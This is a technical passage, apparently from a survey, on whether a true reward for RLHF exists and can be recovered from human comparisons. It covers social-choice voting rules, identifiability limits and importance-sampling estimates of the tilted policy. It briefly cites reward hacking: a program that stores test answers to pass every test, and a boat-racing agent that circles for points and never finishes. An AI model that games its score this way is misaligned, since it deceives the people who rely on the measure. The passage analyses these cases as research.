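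We cannot tell from these rates alone whether people make mistakes or want different things. Suppose every labeller picks the better of two responses 80% of the time. Two labellers will then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). They will agree just as often if 80% of people always prefer one response and 20% always prefer the other. We could tell the two cases apart by asking the same people again. Labellers who make random mistakes would repeat their own choice only 68% of the time, while people with settled preferences would always repeat theirs.

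Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show in *Distributional Preference Learning* that some of this disagreement comes from "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a labeller's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the labeller is or what instructions they received. Standard reward learning treats all of the disagreement as noise. In one public dataset, half the labels reflected which response was more helpful and half which was less harmful. The team trained reward models that output a range of scores for each response, then estimated how much of the variation in scores the responses themselves accounted for. In one version of the method, this share was 89% for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined, which shows that much of the apparent noise in the combined data came from mixing two standards.

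The mixture also affected which responses scored well. In a test on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above the safe one 25% of the time. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels did so 4% of the time, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

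When people's preferences really differ, a single reward has to combine them. Suppose that half of those who ask for comments on a poem want blunt criticism and half want encouragement, and that each person scores their preferred style 1 and the other −1. Both styles average 0, so optimising the average favours neither. If everyone scores a noncommittal reply 0.1, it has the highest average, although it is nobody's first choice. In this case the model could ask which style the user wants, but that isn't an option when one answer must serve everyone.

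Averages also don't show how benefits are distributed. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but multiplying the utilities of one person from each half gives 4 for the first and 3 for the second, so a rule based on products favours the response that benefits everyone equally. The individual preferences don't determine which rule to use, so someone has to choose.

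### The voting rule inside reward learning

Reward models trained on comparisons do not even compute average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a university admissions chatbot for school students that can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility when it mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 units. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 1.2, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those comparisons scores the omission higher by log 4, or about 1.39. The tilted policy multiplies the odds of omission by 16 at β = 0.5 and by about a million at β = 0.1. Averaging utilities would correct this, although Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

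With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to give every response its own score, the learned reward provably ranks responses by their Borda count. This count, which comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule, is the average probability that a randomly chosen labeller prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative.

Other voting rules can give different results. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) illustrates this with 23 voters who rank three options.

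| Ranking, best to worst | Voters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 |
| A, C, B | 4 |
| B, C, A | 9 |
| C, A, B | 4 |
| C, B, A | 2 |

The Borda rule gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which the fewest voters rank first, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. A third rule, ranked pairs, elects B. The Borda winner also depends on which options are on the ballot. If we add a paraphrase of C that voters rank above or below C at random, B wins by 37 points to 36.5. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity a particular problem for language models, which produce many near-copies of the same answer.

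A majority of these voters prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. Each voter is consistent, but no scores for A, B and C can reproduce this cycle. Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 shows that the problem is general. Suppose there are three or more options and a method that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks each pair using only people's views on that pair. Then one person's preferences always prevail. Because the theorem applies to rankings, adding up strengths of preference avoids it, but only if a point represents the same amount of value for everyone.

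Another response is to do without a score. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, which are probability distributions over responses that no other distribution beats by average majority margin. For the 23 voters, the maximal lottery assigns probability 3/11 to A, 7/11 to B and 1/11 to C. Some training methods aim for such a lottery directly by having a model compete against earlier versions of itself.

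### Responses that affect other people

All these rules assume that we can judge a response without knowing what other users receive. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that, on a controversial question, fairness may count against always giving the same answer, because any one answer leaves out some relevant considerations.

Suppose, for example, that an assistant recommends one of two beaches to each person in a town. The large beach is always worth 0.4 to a visitor. The small one gets crowded, so it is worth 1 − p, where p is the share of people who go there. If everyone follows the advice, the average value is p(1 − p) + 0.4(1 − p). Sending everyone to the small beach gives 0 and sending everyone to the large one gives 0.4, but sending 30% to the small beach gives 0.49.

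No fixed r*(x, y) describes this situation, because the value of recommending the small beach depends on the policy. The derivation of the tilted policy holds the reward of each response constant while π varies, so it does not apply here. A designer could choose scores and a β that produce the 30% split, but those scores would not measure the value of the recommendations.

### Whether a gold reward exists

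Critics of the idea differ in how far they go. Korbak and colleagues say the notion of a true reward is problematic because people's preferences differ. Conitzer and colleagues object to RLHF's assumption that human choices reflect one true reward plus noise, and want developers to choose openly how to combine preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a reward function can capture the values of even one person. They propose aligning an assistant with standards suited to its role, negotiated by the people it affects.

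A defender can reply that r* only has to be a consistent standard of evaluation and need not represent anyone's preferences. The framework of Huang and colleagues requires little more. A proof checker satisfies nearly every condition discussed above. Its verdict doesn't depend on how someone words a question, it covers every proof in its language, it doesn't change from day to day, and there are no conflicting opinions to combine. Strength of preference also doesn't matter if all valid proofs are equally good. The reply works well for mathematics and much of programming, although a program can pass its tests and still be wrong.

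For open-ended advice, consistency is too weak a requirement, since even scoring answers by their length is consistent. The Borda rule, instant-runoff voting and ranked pairs each produce a consistent ranking for the 23 voters, but each gives a different winner. The dispute is therefore less about whether a suitable function exists than about whether any one of them can legitimately count as what people want.

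The two positions are partly compatible. Developers could score answers against the negotiated standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour and use the result as r*. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. They would object to a single score for everything a general assistant does, because some values may have no common measure. On balance, the defender's reply successfully defends the theorems for any task, but it justifies r* as the right target only where people already agree on how to judge success.

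### Idealisation or approximation

A distinction from the philosophy of science helps identify what kind of simplification the gold reward is. In *Approximation and Idealization*, Norton (2012) defines an approximation as an inexact description of a real system, and an idealisation as a separate system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties provide an inexact description of the real one.

Norton's example is a body falling through a medium with weak resistance. Its speed after t seconds is (g/k)(1 − exp(−kt)), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures friction. For small kt this is close to gt. With k = 0.1 per second, gt is about 5% too high after one second. As a statement about the real body, "its speed is gt" is an approximation. It becomes an idealisation if we introduce a second, imaginary body that falls in a vacuum and whose speed is exactly gt.

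Similarly, a perfect score for a user's preferences is an exact property of an imaginary user whose preferences are complete, stable and measurable on one scale. It describes real users only inexactly, so this gold reward belongs to an idealisation. The reward model of Gao and colleagues is a real system that stands in for another, so Norton would call it a model. Norton notes that a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block when we study how blocks stack, but not when we study how they float. In the same way, the reward model is suitable for studying how a proxy departs from the source of its labels, but not how those labels depart from what people intend. A physician's label is an approximation, because it describes the quality of a particular note inexactly.

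Some approximations have no corresponding idealisation. As a sphere grows, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches zero, but there is no infinite sphere with a ratio of zero, because every point in space is a finite distance from any centre. The same can happen with human preferences. As a panel of labellers grows, the share who prefer A to B converges to a definite value, as do the shares who prefer B to C and C to A. If all three shares are majorities, the preferences form a cycle. The shares still describe the population accurately, but no ideal user with consistent preferences could match them.

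The existence of the tilted policy is less doubtful than that of the gold reward. Once we fix a reward, a reference policy and β, the tilted policy exists and exactly solves the stated problem, provided that Z is finite. It becomes an idealisation when researchers use it to describe a trained model, because only a perfect optimiser with no limits on its choice of policy would be sure to produce it. Dandapanthula and colleagues explicitly call this a simplifying assumption. The assumption can be a poor one, as in Dymetman's toy example, where the trained network collapsed onto one of nine correct sequences. If the policy is tilted towards r* rather than a learned reward, every doubt about whether r* exists also applies to the policy.

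Researchers also treat the gold-optimal policy as the goal of alignment, a purpose the falling body does not have. Mäki (2019), in *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions*, groups the ideal gas with the perfectly just society because both depart from the facts. But physicists correct the ideal gas law when a real gas does not obey it, while reformers try to correct a society that is unjust. Similarly, a mismatch between the gold-optimal policy and a trained model counts against the formula when researchers are predicting the results of training, but against the model when the policy is their goal. The judgement against the model is only as sound as the case for r* as the right standard.

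## Why the gold reward cannot be observed or recovered

Suppose that a gold reward exists for some task and is the right standard for it. A developer who wants the tilted policy still needs the reward's values, and could either ask for scores directly or infer them from data that people can afford to collect. The argument that both routes fail has three premises:

1. Optimisation needs more scores than anyone could obtain from r* itself.
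2. Affordable data fit many rewards equally well, and those rewards lead to different policies.
3. The data record people's choices, which depend on their attention and mistakes as well as on r*.

Premise 1 closes the direct route. Either premise 2 or premise 3 would be enough to close the other.

### How many scores optimisation needs

Best-of-N sampling needs N scores for each prompt. Gao and colleagues took N as far as 60,000 to check a formula they had fitted to values up to 1,000. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts and tried many values of N on them, which took 1,048,576 gold scores. A reinforcement learning run that draws eight responses to each of 128 prompts at every step also needs about a million scores over 1,000 steps. Experts couldn't score these responses in advance, because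 each step samples them from the current policy.

Both groups could afford this because their gold reward was another model. The physician reviews that Dandapanthula and colleagues treat as the true reward cost far more. Suppose a physician takes five minutes to review a note and charges $150 an hour. Two hundred reviews would take about 17 hours and cost $2,500. A million would take 83,000 hours, or about 46 working years, and cost $12.5 million. Even at thirty seconds a note, a million reviews would cost $1.25 million for one run, and developers usually need many runs.

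Pairwise choices are quicker to make than careful reviews, but each one carries little information. When people are almost evenly split between two responses, it takes about 385 independent judgements to estimate the share who prefer one of them, with a margin of error of five percentage points at 95% confidence.

Premise 1 is about how much work it takes to judge responses, so it fails when only a few responses matter. Someone writing an important letter can read 16 drafts and pick the best. If the drafts' rewards follow a normal distribution and the person chooses correctly, the chosen draft's reward will on average be almost 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. A developer training a general assistant can't ask users to do this for a million responses, so the developer has to generalise from a sample.

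### What comparisons leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that several rewards can fit the data equally well even when the data are unlimited. Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward is used. Here, it is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data have the same tilted policy.

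A shift that depends only on the prompt passes this test only if it adds the same amount to every response's score. If labellers never compared one group of responses with another, each group has its own undetermined constant. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the condition that rules this out for a fixed set of items. The comparisons must be "strongly connected", meaning that a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. Suppose labellers compared A with B and C with D, but never across the pairs. Adding 5 to the scores of C and D changes no predicted choice in the data, but at β = 0.5 it multiplies the odds of C relative to A by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

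Comparisons also don't determine the scale of the reward. The Bradley–Terry formula can divide the gap in reward by a temperature τ, which measures how erratic the labeller is. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) points out that multiplying the reward and the temperature by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. Standard reward training sets τ to 1. If the true value is 2, the learned reward will be half of r*, and optimising it with a given β will produce the policy that r* would have produced with 2β. The developer could compensate by halving β, but can't tell from the comparisons that this is necessary. And if labellers are more erratic about medical questions than about poems, no single β will be right for both.

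*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that if the amount of noise can differ between responses, comparisons alone cannot determine the mean and spread of people's valuations of a response. It proposes also collecting absolute judgements of whether each response clears two fixed thresholds. If 84% of people place a response above 0 and 50% place it above 1, and their valuations follow a normal distribution, the mean and standard deviation must both be 1. These judgements supply the missing scale, but they bring back the inconsistency that led Ziegler and colleagues to prefer comparisons to absolute ratings.

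Random disagreement is useful because the frequency of each choice indicates the size of the reward gap. If labellers always picked the better response, comparisons would reveal only the order of the responses, and any scores in that order would fit. Training would not settle on one set of scores, because doubling every gap in a correct ranking always lowers the Bradley–Terry loss. In the three-response example, rewards with the same ranking gave B anywhere from 37% to 99% of the probability. Gao and colleagues used noiseless labels, then rescaled each proxy to match probabilities that included the gold model's confidence. A developer without a gold model could not do this rescaling. Best-of-N avoids the problem because it depends only on which response scores highest.

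### Responses that nobody compared

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that Bradley–Terry training recovers the true choice probabilities for the pairs that appear in the data, given unlimited data and a model that can represent those probabilities. The guarantee doesn't extend to responses outside the comparisons. If each response had its own independent score, the score of an unseen response could be anything.

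A reward model is a neural network, so it gives similar scores to similar responses and can generalise beyond its training comparisons. To measure how well reward models generalise, Pukdee and colleagues trained simple ones on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets. They tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions, using labels from a stronger reward model. They also computed the "connectivity" between each training set and the test set. When connectivity is low, two rewards can agree closely on the training comparisons and still differ widely on the test responses.

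| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Average reward gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the models did generalise. The two datasets that emphasise safety had the lowest connectivity and did worst. But SHP had the highest connectivity and came second, so connectivity was not the only influence. Pukdee and colleagues attribute UltraFeedback's lead to its larger reward gaps, which make pairs easier to rank correctly.

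A judge can be accurate on average and still be very wrong on a few responses. Dandapanthula and colleagues construct a case in which a good answer has a true reward of 0 and bad answers have −1, but an automated judge gives the bad ones a positive score. Suppose that score is 1, so the residual is 2 on every bad answer, and the reference policy produces a bad answer once in a thousand attempts. On samples from the reference policy, the judge's mean squared error is 0.001 × 2² = 0.004, which looks excellent. An expert who labelled 500 of these samples would have a 61% chance of seeing no bad answer, and so no sign of the error. Yet the policy tilted towards the judge's score at β = 0.1 gives bad answers about 96% of the time.

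### A ceiling on what comparisons can buy

More comparisons should narrow these gaps, and Aouad and colleagues study how much the extra data can increase reward. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, but they reported no simple law for the effect of data above that number.

The theory of Aouad and colleagues uses a simplified world. There is a large stock of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random subset of the stock relevant, and p is the probability that any given response belongs to it. A larger p means that comparisons made for one prompt are more often useful for another. Labellers compare M pairs, which someone has chosen without knowing the rewards or which prompt will come up. A policy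 then picks a relevant response, using the comparisons however it likes, while staying within K nats of a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Its average gain in gold reward over the reference policy satisfies

gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The bound combines two upper limits. The limit involving K is the square-root rule derived earlier, which applies because rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed.

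The other ceiling comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The policy therefore cannot beat someone who knows the exact rewards of all the compared responses and picks the best relevant one, or settles for a gain of zero if none is above average. Let G be that person's gain. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are relevant, and for any t > 0 this gives

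E[exp(tG)] ≤ 1 + 2pM · exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2).

By Jensen's inequality, t times the average of G is at most the logarithm of the left-hand side. Dividing by t gives

E[G] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2,

and the best choice of t makes the right-hand side σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the ceiling slowly. With σ = p = 1, the data ceiling is 3.77 for 600 comparisons and 5.16 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%. Doubling the 600-comparison ceiling would take about a trillion comparisons. If only 1% of responses are relevant to a given prompt, the ceilings fall to 2.26 and 4.17, a larger increase of 84% but from a lower start. The formula also indicates how far to optimise. At p = 1, increasing the KL budget beyond 7.1 nats cannot raise the bound with 600 comparisons. With 300,000, the limit is 13.3 nats.

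Aouad and colleagues prove that the bound has roughly the right form. If labellers compare every pair within a fixed set of about √(2M) responses, a policy can use the ranking to gain close to σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}) when both K and p√(2M) are large. Taking the square root of M only halves its logarithm, so the two bounds differ by a factor of at most about √2. The same holds for noisy labels when each response is ranked by its share of wins, although this may take much more data.

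The most questionable assumption is that the rewards are independent, which means that a comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair. A real reward model can learn from a preference for one polite answer that people like polite answers in general. The parameter p allows for some reuse across prompts, but not for this kind of learning. The bound is therefore unproven for real language models, and its relevance to them has to be tested by experiment.

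Aouad and colleagues used a published reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter model and paired them to make 300,000 comparisons. They then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they found the N at which best-of-N gave the highest average gold reward on the test prompts. Across ten of the smallest proxies, trained on noiseless labels, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) fit these peaks with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for a curve based on √M and 0.571 for one based on M.

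The evidence for the exact formula is weaker. A curve based on log M, without the square root, had an R² of 0.990 for the same proxies, and a statistical test could not distinguish between the two. The tests supported the square root for the larger proxies with noiseless labels, where its R² was between 0.970 and 0.989. In the noisy experiments, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. The square-root curve's R² fell to between 0.947 and 0.963, and the log M curve fitted very slightly better for the smallest proxies. Results were similar when the team replaced best-of-N with an approximation to the tilted policy.

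The experiment also provides little evidence about the numerical ceiling, because a and b could take whatever values fitted best. It varied the number of prompts along with the number of comparisons. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000, and some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts. The results do support steeply diminishing returns to data. They may overstate how well the proxies perform, because Aouad and colleagues used the gold scores to find the best N, which a developer who cannot observe r* would have to guess.

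### Choices that reflect more than the reward

So far the labels have been honest reports of r*, perhaps with random noise. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, considers labellers with limited time and attention. In this model, the log-odds of choosing one response over another are

default tendency + attention × (difference in reward),

where the reward is the one the labeller would assign after considering everything relevant. Attention can vary from pair to pair. The default tendency covers influences such as the order of the responses, their format and their confident tone.

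A near 50–50 split between labellers then has two possible explanations. The two responses may have almost equal rewards ("hard because close"), or their rewards may differ greatly in a way that is difficult to notice ("hard because hidden"). Suppose one medical answer is correct and another is fluent but gives the wrong dose. If labellers don't check the dose, they may split evenly, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices will assign the two answers equal rewards. If fluency sways them, most will choose the wrong answer. More votes of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of their mistaken preference.

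Uneven attention can make the learned ranking wrong even when a majority of labellers judges each pair correctly. Xing gives an example with rewards of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Suppose 60% of labellers choose A over B, 60% choose A over C, and 88% choose B over C because the difference between B and C is much easier to see. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the fitted reward again follows the Borda rule and ranks B above A, because B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins only 60%.

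One can test for some of these distortions. If a single reward explains the votes, the log-odds around any cycle of comparisons must add up to zero. In the example, the log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 2 for B over C and −0.4 for C over A, which add up to 2. Xing examined human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models, and found larger departures from zero than sampling noise would produce, so no single reward can reproduce the votes exactly. Inattention may not be the cause, since groups of people with different preferences can also produce such departures. The test also misses any bias that behaves exactly like extra reward, such as a consistent preference for a familiar format, because the log-odds still add up to zero.

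Xing proves that no statistical method can separate reward, attention and default tendencies from comparisons alone. For any reward and any levels of attention, some set of default tendencies reproduces the data perfectly. Setting the default tendencies to zero helps only partly, because every reward that ranks each compared pair as the majority does still fits the data, given suitable levels of attention.

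### Preferences and errors of judgement

This is a special case of an older argument. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward and a "planner", the rule that turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both from it.

A labeller who always picks the longer of two answers may like long answers and choose well. They may instead want accurate answers and wrongly treat length as a sign of accuracy, or want short answers and consistently choose the opposite of what they want. In all three cases, the labeller would make the same choices in every possible comparison.

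Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward. For any behaviour and any reward, we can define a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is, so the planner and reward together fit the behaviour perfectly. A cautious policy does not avoid the problem, because whatever policy an AI system follows, some reward that fits the person's behaviour makes the system's loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

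Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest theory that fits the evidence, as scientists often do, cannot reliably distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both the reward and the planner, which turns the reward into behaviour. A short extra instruction can reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The behaviour stays the same, so both theories fit equally well and are almost equally simple.

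They also claim that absurd explanations, such as that a person has no preferences and mechanically follows a list of actions, are simpler than any reasonable one. They argue that a reasonable explanation must specify the size of every bias, which requires information that the behaviour does not contain. This argument is informal, and they label it a conjecture. One objection is that the true explanation, however complicated, may itself be the shortest program that generates the behaviour. Another is that a similar argument would seem to undermine physics, since one can always replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens. These objections don't affect the argument about reversed signs.

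The single assumption that people choose better options more often than worse ones deals with reversed signs. Few would dispute it, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that some minimal set of such assumptions will be enough. They observe that people routinely judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree, so people must already share such assumptions.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested the idea on simulated agents moving around a grid. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged risks. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate an agent's planning, assuming that the agent plans the same way in similar tasks, and that either it plans nearly optimally or its reward is known in some tasks. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong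 ones, but the network planned imperfectly, and the resulting errors were much larger than the benefit.

Knowing the reward has helped researchers infer people's beliefs in a narrower setting. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes research on professional tennis players, whose reward is 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With the reward fixed, and some restrictions on what the players could believe, researchers could infer how the players thought different serves affected their chances of winning. Developers could do something similar by including comparisons whose right answer they know, such as a pair in which they have planted an error. That would measure how often labellers miss the kinds of error developers can produce, but not how often they miss errors the developers would also miss.

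How much of the reward can be recovered depends heavily on how people are assumed to choose their actions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning to act well. If their average regret disappears over time, their behaviour generally reveals only which action is best in each situation, not how much better it is. If the probability that they choose an action instead rises exponentially with its value, the error in the inferred reward is bounded. The Bradley–Terry formula rests on this second assumption, which is unrealistic because people would have to know the value of every action exactly. More realistic assumptions can be less useful for recovering the reward. Many people discount the future steeply at first and then more gradually, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*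 (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that their behaviour generally does not determine the reward well enough to identify the best policy.

r* can be inferred from behaviour only with assumptions about people, and reward learning always involves some. But a developer cannot check these assumptions using the comparisons alone. If they are wrong, the learned reward can fit the choices very well and still be far from r*.

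### Answers that a program can check

Automatically checkable tasks are the best counterexample to the argument. In *Beyond Normalization*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a program's score for each answer, 1 or 0, as the reward in the standard KL-regularised objective. Computers can check a million responses at little cost, so premise 1 fails. Premises 2 and 3 are irrelevant because the developer observes the reward directly and doesn't need to infer it from people's choices.

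But the reward is gold only for the property that the program checks. A proof checker without bugs can guarantee that a formal statement has been proved, but it cannot guarantee that the statement is the one the mathematician had in mind. For example, in the proof language Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone could correctly prove that a − b is never negative, although the ordinary statement is false. A person still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, but only once per problem, however many proofs the model attempts.

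A test suite is further from the gold reward, since a program can pass every test and still be wrong. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of passing 100 randomly chosen tests, and one that stores the expected answers to a fixed set of tests will pass them all.

Optimising for test results does not remove wrong programs that pass the tests. Suppose the reference policy writes a correct program 10% of the time, a wrong program that passes the tests 5% of the time, and a program that fails them 85% of the time. Among passing programs, the tilted policy keeps the original ratio of two correct programs to one wrong one. As β shrinks, the share of correct programs rises towards two-thirds, and the share of wrong programs that pass rises towards one-third. Adding tests that catch the wrong programs would improve the ratio, but training harder on the same tests would not.

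Automatic scores can also differ from the goal in ways nobody anticipated. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, which earned a high score by crashing round in circles and never finished the race. The score was exact and easy to compute, but it was a poor measure of what the designers wanted, which was for the agent to win races.

Gold rewards are therefore accessible for some tasks, but only where people can state exactly what they want and a program can verify it. Even then, knowing the reward of any given response is not enough to compute the tilted policy. Kim and colleagues still describe its partition function as intractable, because it sums over every possible output.

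## Why the sum over all responses cannot be computed

Even if a developer could look up r*(x, y) instantly for any response, they would still have to derive the tilted policy from the reward. The objective contains two sums over every possible response, the expected reward and the KL divergence, and the formula for the optimum contains a third, the partition function Z.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, responses of exactly 100 tokens. A computer that had checked a billion billion responses a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶, which is not enough even for the roughly 10⁴⁷ responses of ten tokens.

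Papers often call the exact optimum infeasible or intractable for this reason, but those words can refer to four different tasks:

- **Enumeration:** adding up the terms of the sum one by one.
- **Estimation:** approximating the sum from a sample of responses.
- **Sampling:** drawing responses from the tilted policy.
- **Representation:** finding network weights that give every response its tilted probability.

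The huge number of possible responses rules out adding up the terms one by one, but does not by itself rule out other methods. For example, the mean reward of 1,000 sampled responses has a standard error of about 3% of the reward's standard deviation, whether the model could have produced a million responses or 10⁴⁷⁰. Some enormous sums also have short formulas. If a model chose each token independently and the reward were the sum of separate token scores, Z would be a product of 100 sums with 50,000 terms each. This shortcut is not available for real language models, because they choose each token based on all the earlier ones and rewards usually depend on the whole response.

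### Estimating the partition function

Z is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference policy. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, point out that Z therefore depends only on how rewards are distributed under that policy. Z is hard to compute because the exponential can make very rare responses contribute most of the average, not because of the number of responses in itself.

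Take a reward that is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p be the reference policy's chance of answering correctly. Then

Z = 1 − p + p·exp(1/β).

With p = 0.0001 and β = 0.1, exp(1/β) is about 22,026 and Z is about 3.20. The tilted policy answers correctly about 69% of the time (2.20/3.20). Suppose we don't know p and estimate Z from a sample.

| Reference samples | Chance of no correct answer | Estimate of Z with none correct | Estimate of Z with one correct |
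|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 221 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1 | 23 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 1 | 3.2 |

With 1,000 samples, we will usually conclude that Z = 1 and that optimisation cannot improve the policy. If the samples include a correct answer, the estimate is at least 23, which is far too high. The estimates average 3.20 over many repetitions, but no single set of 1,000 samples can produce an estimate near 3.20.

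We could not tell from the sample that the estimate had failed. The effective sample size, a common check on such estimates, falls when a few responses carry most of the weight. In a sample with no correct answers, every response has the same weight, so the effective sample size is as high as it can be.

### How many samples are enough

Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution using samples from another. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, in a fairly general setting, this takes about exp(KL) samples, where KL here is KL(π_tilted‖π_ref). A typical response from the tilted policy is roughly exp(KL) times as probable under that policy as under the reference policy, so we need about that many reference samples to find responses like it.

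In the example, the divergence is 5.71 nats, which suggests about 300 samples. Yet 300 samples would miss every correct answer 97% of the time. The full theorem, which *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates, explains the discrepancy. Let w be the ratio π_tilted(y)/π_ref(y). With exp(KL + t) samples, the average relative error of the estimate of Z is at most

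exp(−t/4) + 2√P( log w > KL + t/2 ),

where the probability is under the tilted policy. The rule of thumb works when log w is usually close to its average, which is the KL divergence. Here log w is 8.84 for correct answers and −1.16 for wrong ones, so it is never close to 5.71. The square-root term vanishes only at about 156,000 samples, where the theorem guarantees an average error of at most 21%.

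The χ² divergence, which is the variance of w under the reference policy, is a better guide in this case. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) shows that when this variance is finite, accurate estimates for a broad class of functions need a number of samples comparable to it. In the example, the variance is about 4,730. With n samples, the estimate of Z has a relative standard error of √(χ²/n), so an error of 10% takes about 473,000 samples. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that exp(KL) is at most χ² + 1 but can be smaller by any amount, because the χ² divergence is much more sensitive to rare, very large weights.

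If the rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, far more samples are needed at β = 0.1. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a reasonable estimate of Z would take about e¹⁰⁰ samples per prompt, which they round to 10⁴⁰, though it is closer to 3 × 10⁴³. The KL criterion gives e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, which is also impractical. However, the calculation assumes that the normal curve holds ten standard deviations above the mean, where the tilted policy would have its average reward. A real model may have no responses that good. Z would then be much smaller and easier to estimate, but we could not tell from a sample of ordinary size which case we were in.

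### Estimating the gain and the divergence

Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the same kind of sample to estimate how much reward the tilted policy would gain and how far it would drift, without training anything. They draw n responses from the reference policy and give response i the weight

w_i = exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β).

The estimates are then

gain ≈ Σ_i w_i r′_i − (1/n) Σ_i r′_i

KL ≈ (1/β) Σ_i w_i r_i − log Ẑ,

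where Ẑ is the sample average of exp(r_i/β). The reward r determines the tilt and r′ measures the result, so both equal r* if the developer can observe it. The paper's definition of the gain estimator appears to swap r and r′ in one term, but its covariance theorem and its convergence proof use the order given here.

The method can work well with very few samples. In the earlier three-response example, A, B and C had reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02 and rewards of 0, 1 and −1. Suppose ten samples contain seven As and three Bs. At β = 0.5, the estimated gain is 0.46 and the estimated divergence is 0.45 nats, compared with exact values of 0.485 and 0.47.

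Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that about 1,000 responses per prompt were usually enough for summaries and for safe answers to harmful requests, though small values of β needed more. Samples of 10 or 100 underestimated the achievable reward, while the curves for 1,000 and 10,000 almost coincided over most of the range. This agreement is encouraging but can't rule out rare responses that are much better than any in the sample. In the example with one correct answer in 10,000, samples of 100 and 1,000 would both give Z = 1 about 90% of the time.

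The number of samples also puts a hard ceiling on the divergence that the method can report. From the definitions, log(n·w_i) = r_i/β − log Ẑ, so the KL estimate equals

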